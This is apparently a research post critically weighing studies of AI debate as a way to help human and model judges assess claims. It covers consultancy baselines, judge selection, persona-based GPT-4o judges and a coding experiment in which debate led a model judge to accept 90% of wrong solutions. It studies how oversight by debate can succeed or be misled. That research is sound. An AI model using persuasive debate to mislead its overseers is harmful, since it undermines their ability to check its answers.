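Sceptics were no less accurate than other judges under either protocol, so their general views may not have misled them about many of these claims. One claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, and a person can distrust vaccines without having any opinion about that. The smaller benefit of debate for sceptics is therefore weak evidence that debate helped least the people who most needed correcting. Grouping the judges by their first answer to each claim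 would be a better test of correction.

### The same judges, with more practice

The researchers ran the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful on average and had already practiced on several consultancies. Either difference could explain part of debate's lead. The term *u* in the model corrects for some of the selection but not for the practice. Assigning judges to the protocols at random would have avoided both problems.

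The judges' confidence before each session provides a partial check. The Brier score is the average of

(confidence that the answer is right − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Protocol | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |

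Judges started with almost the same score in debate and consultancy, so those chosen for the debates don't seem to have known more about the claims, though they may have been better at weighing arguments. At the start, both groups would have scored better by answering 50% every time. After debate, judges did slightly better than that baseline, while those in consultancy did considerably worse than it and were often overconfident.

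An earlier workshop version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* covered only COVID-19. The later version adds climate change and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, which implies a lead of only about 4 points on climate.

### Did judges simply see more evidence?

Debate could have beaten consultancy here even without any refutation, because only the debates guaranteed that the judge heard the case for the truth. In the self-play experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, showing the judge arguments from two separate advisers side by side removed most of debate's lead over consultancy. Rahman and colleagues had no comparable condition.

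Two language models labeled how the advisers tried to persuade. By both models' labels, debaters cited conflicting evidence in 67% of cases, and consultants did so in 43% to 56%. Debaters pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% to 8% of cases, and emotional appeals were rare under both protocols. Citing conflicting evidence can refute an opponent, but it also gives the judge more facts, so these figures fit both explanations.

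The honest side may also have had better evidence. The researchers found factual sources easily but often had to search unreliable websites for misinformation. If the honest side wins because more good evidence exists for it, debate could work well on public controversies but still fail on questions where nobody has published the answer.

People can also give up false beliefs without hearing a debate. *Quantifying the Impact of Skeptical Science Rebuttals in Reducing Climate Misperceptions* (2025) surveyed visitors to a website with 250 rebuttals of climate misinformation, before and after they read one. Reading a rebuttal reduced belief in the myths, most among the readers who had been most mistaken. Those readers had the most room to improve, and they had chosen to visit the site, so the result may not apply to committed sceptics. But it suggests that good evidence from one side can produce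 much of the correction that might be credited to debate.

Writing this kind of rebuttal requires already knowing which side is right. Debate is appealing because a supervisor can set one up without that knowledge.

### Models that play sceptics

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. They gave each copy a persona based on one of the participants, including that person's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

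| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters didn't know | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |

Accuracy was slightly higher when debaters knew the judge's beliefs, even though they could have exploited them. This offers limited reassurance about human judges, because the personas were 7 to 8 points more accurate than the people they imitated. GPT-4o keeps what it has learned about vaccines when prompted to play someone who distrusts them, so its "false belief" is an instruction it may not follow consistently.

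The researchers also measured how often a model and a person gave the same verdict on the same session. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with people 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Both figures are significantly above 50%, but 50% is too low a standard, because two judges who are usually right will often agree even if they make unrelated mistakes. If people are right 70% of the time and personas 78%, unrelated mistakes would produce agreement in

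0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.22 ≈ 61%

of cases. The personas beat that by about 5 points. By the same calculation, GPT-4o without a persona beat its own standard of 58% by about 10. The personas of sceptics did especially badly, since agreement with sceptical judges fell from 70.4% to 64.8% when GPT-4o adopted their views.

Personas raised GPT-4o's agreement with people's verdicts from 52.2% to 64.7% in consultancy, but they are a poor substitute for human judges in debate. The study suggests that a prompt can make GPT-4o judge these claims more accurately, but it provides little evidence about whether debate changes people's minds.

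### A second test with people

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues comes closest to a replication, and it avoided some of these problems. Each participant judged only one session, so nobody carried over practice or beliefs from an earlier one. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with ten specific questions about each.

A judge who believes that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to think that American policy toward them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. The two debaters argued about the policy, each keeping to either the true or the false view of the whole topic.

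Judges' accuracy rose significantly after debates, from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028). Judges who began with low confidence gained more, which suggests that debate may work less well against firm convictions. Mistakes about unfamiliar technologies are also more likely to be guesses than convictions, whereas many people have firm views about vaccines.

The starting figure of 41.3% makes the improvement harder to interpret. If *a* is the share of judges who are right before the debate, *c* the share of mistaken judges whom it corrects and *d* the share of correct judges whom it misleads, the accuracy afterwards is

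*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

If the debate only confused the judges and they all guessed at random afterwards, *c* and *d* would both be 0.5 and accuracy would rise from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half of the actual gain. The published percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after, and 92 judges guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The judges in consultancy didn't improve, but they started at 51%, so confusion couldn't have raised their accuracy. Debate probably did help, but the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value alone would indicate.

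Carro and colleagues tested whether a correction spreads to related beliefs by asking other judges about a different part of the topic after the debate. In the airliner example, they asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transferable benefit, but the change was not significant (*p* = 1.0). Judges may have learned a fact about aviation policy without giving up the general belief behind their mistake.

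Combining judges' answers worked better. Irving and colleagues had suggested that a majority vote might reduce belief bias, and that better judges' votes could count for more. With weighted voting, human accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (*p* = .028), a gain that is much harder to attribute to confusion. However, weighted voting was the best of several group methods, so luck may have exaggerated its advantage.

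The results were less encouraging when judges discussed a case with each other. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even though the judges with the right answer had been more confident. In diverse panels, those in the minority corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. These discussions were among judges, so they don't directly test the claim about debaters, but they suggest that falsehoods can sometimes be more persuasive than the truth.

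In both studies of people, one debater always defended the truth. Without that guarantee, a debate may create a false belief. In one of Elasky and Nakasako's coding experiments, a model judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39% after hearing two separate consultants, and 90% after a debate.

### An open question, not a forecast

Irving and colleagues left open whether skilled debaters would reduce belief bias or exploit it, so either outcome would have fit what they wrote. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggested a threshold of ability, but nobody knew where it was, so it couldn't be used to predict whether debate would correct these judges or mislead them.

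By 2025 it was safe to predict that debate would beat consultancy, which is an easy baseline. Predicting that sceptics would gain from debate would have been riskier, because anyone who expects people to reject unwelcome conclusions would have doubted it. Rahman and colleagues' result for sceptics is too uncertain to confirm either view. By 2026 researchers had a reason, from that study, to expect debate to help people with mistaken beliefs. Carro and colleagues' result is consistent with that expectation, subject to the doubt about confusion.

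Neither study ran the test that Irving and colleagues had described, because both kept the number of rounds fixed. The 2018 question was also about whether people could be argued out of "initially wrong moral sentiments," which is harder to study because moral questions have no agreed answers. For factual beliefs, one risky prediction is that among judges who are at least 80% confident in a false claim, more will switch to the truth after a debate with rebuttals than after reading the same evidence from both sides without rebuttals.
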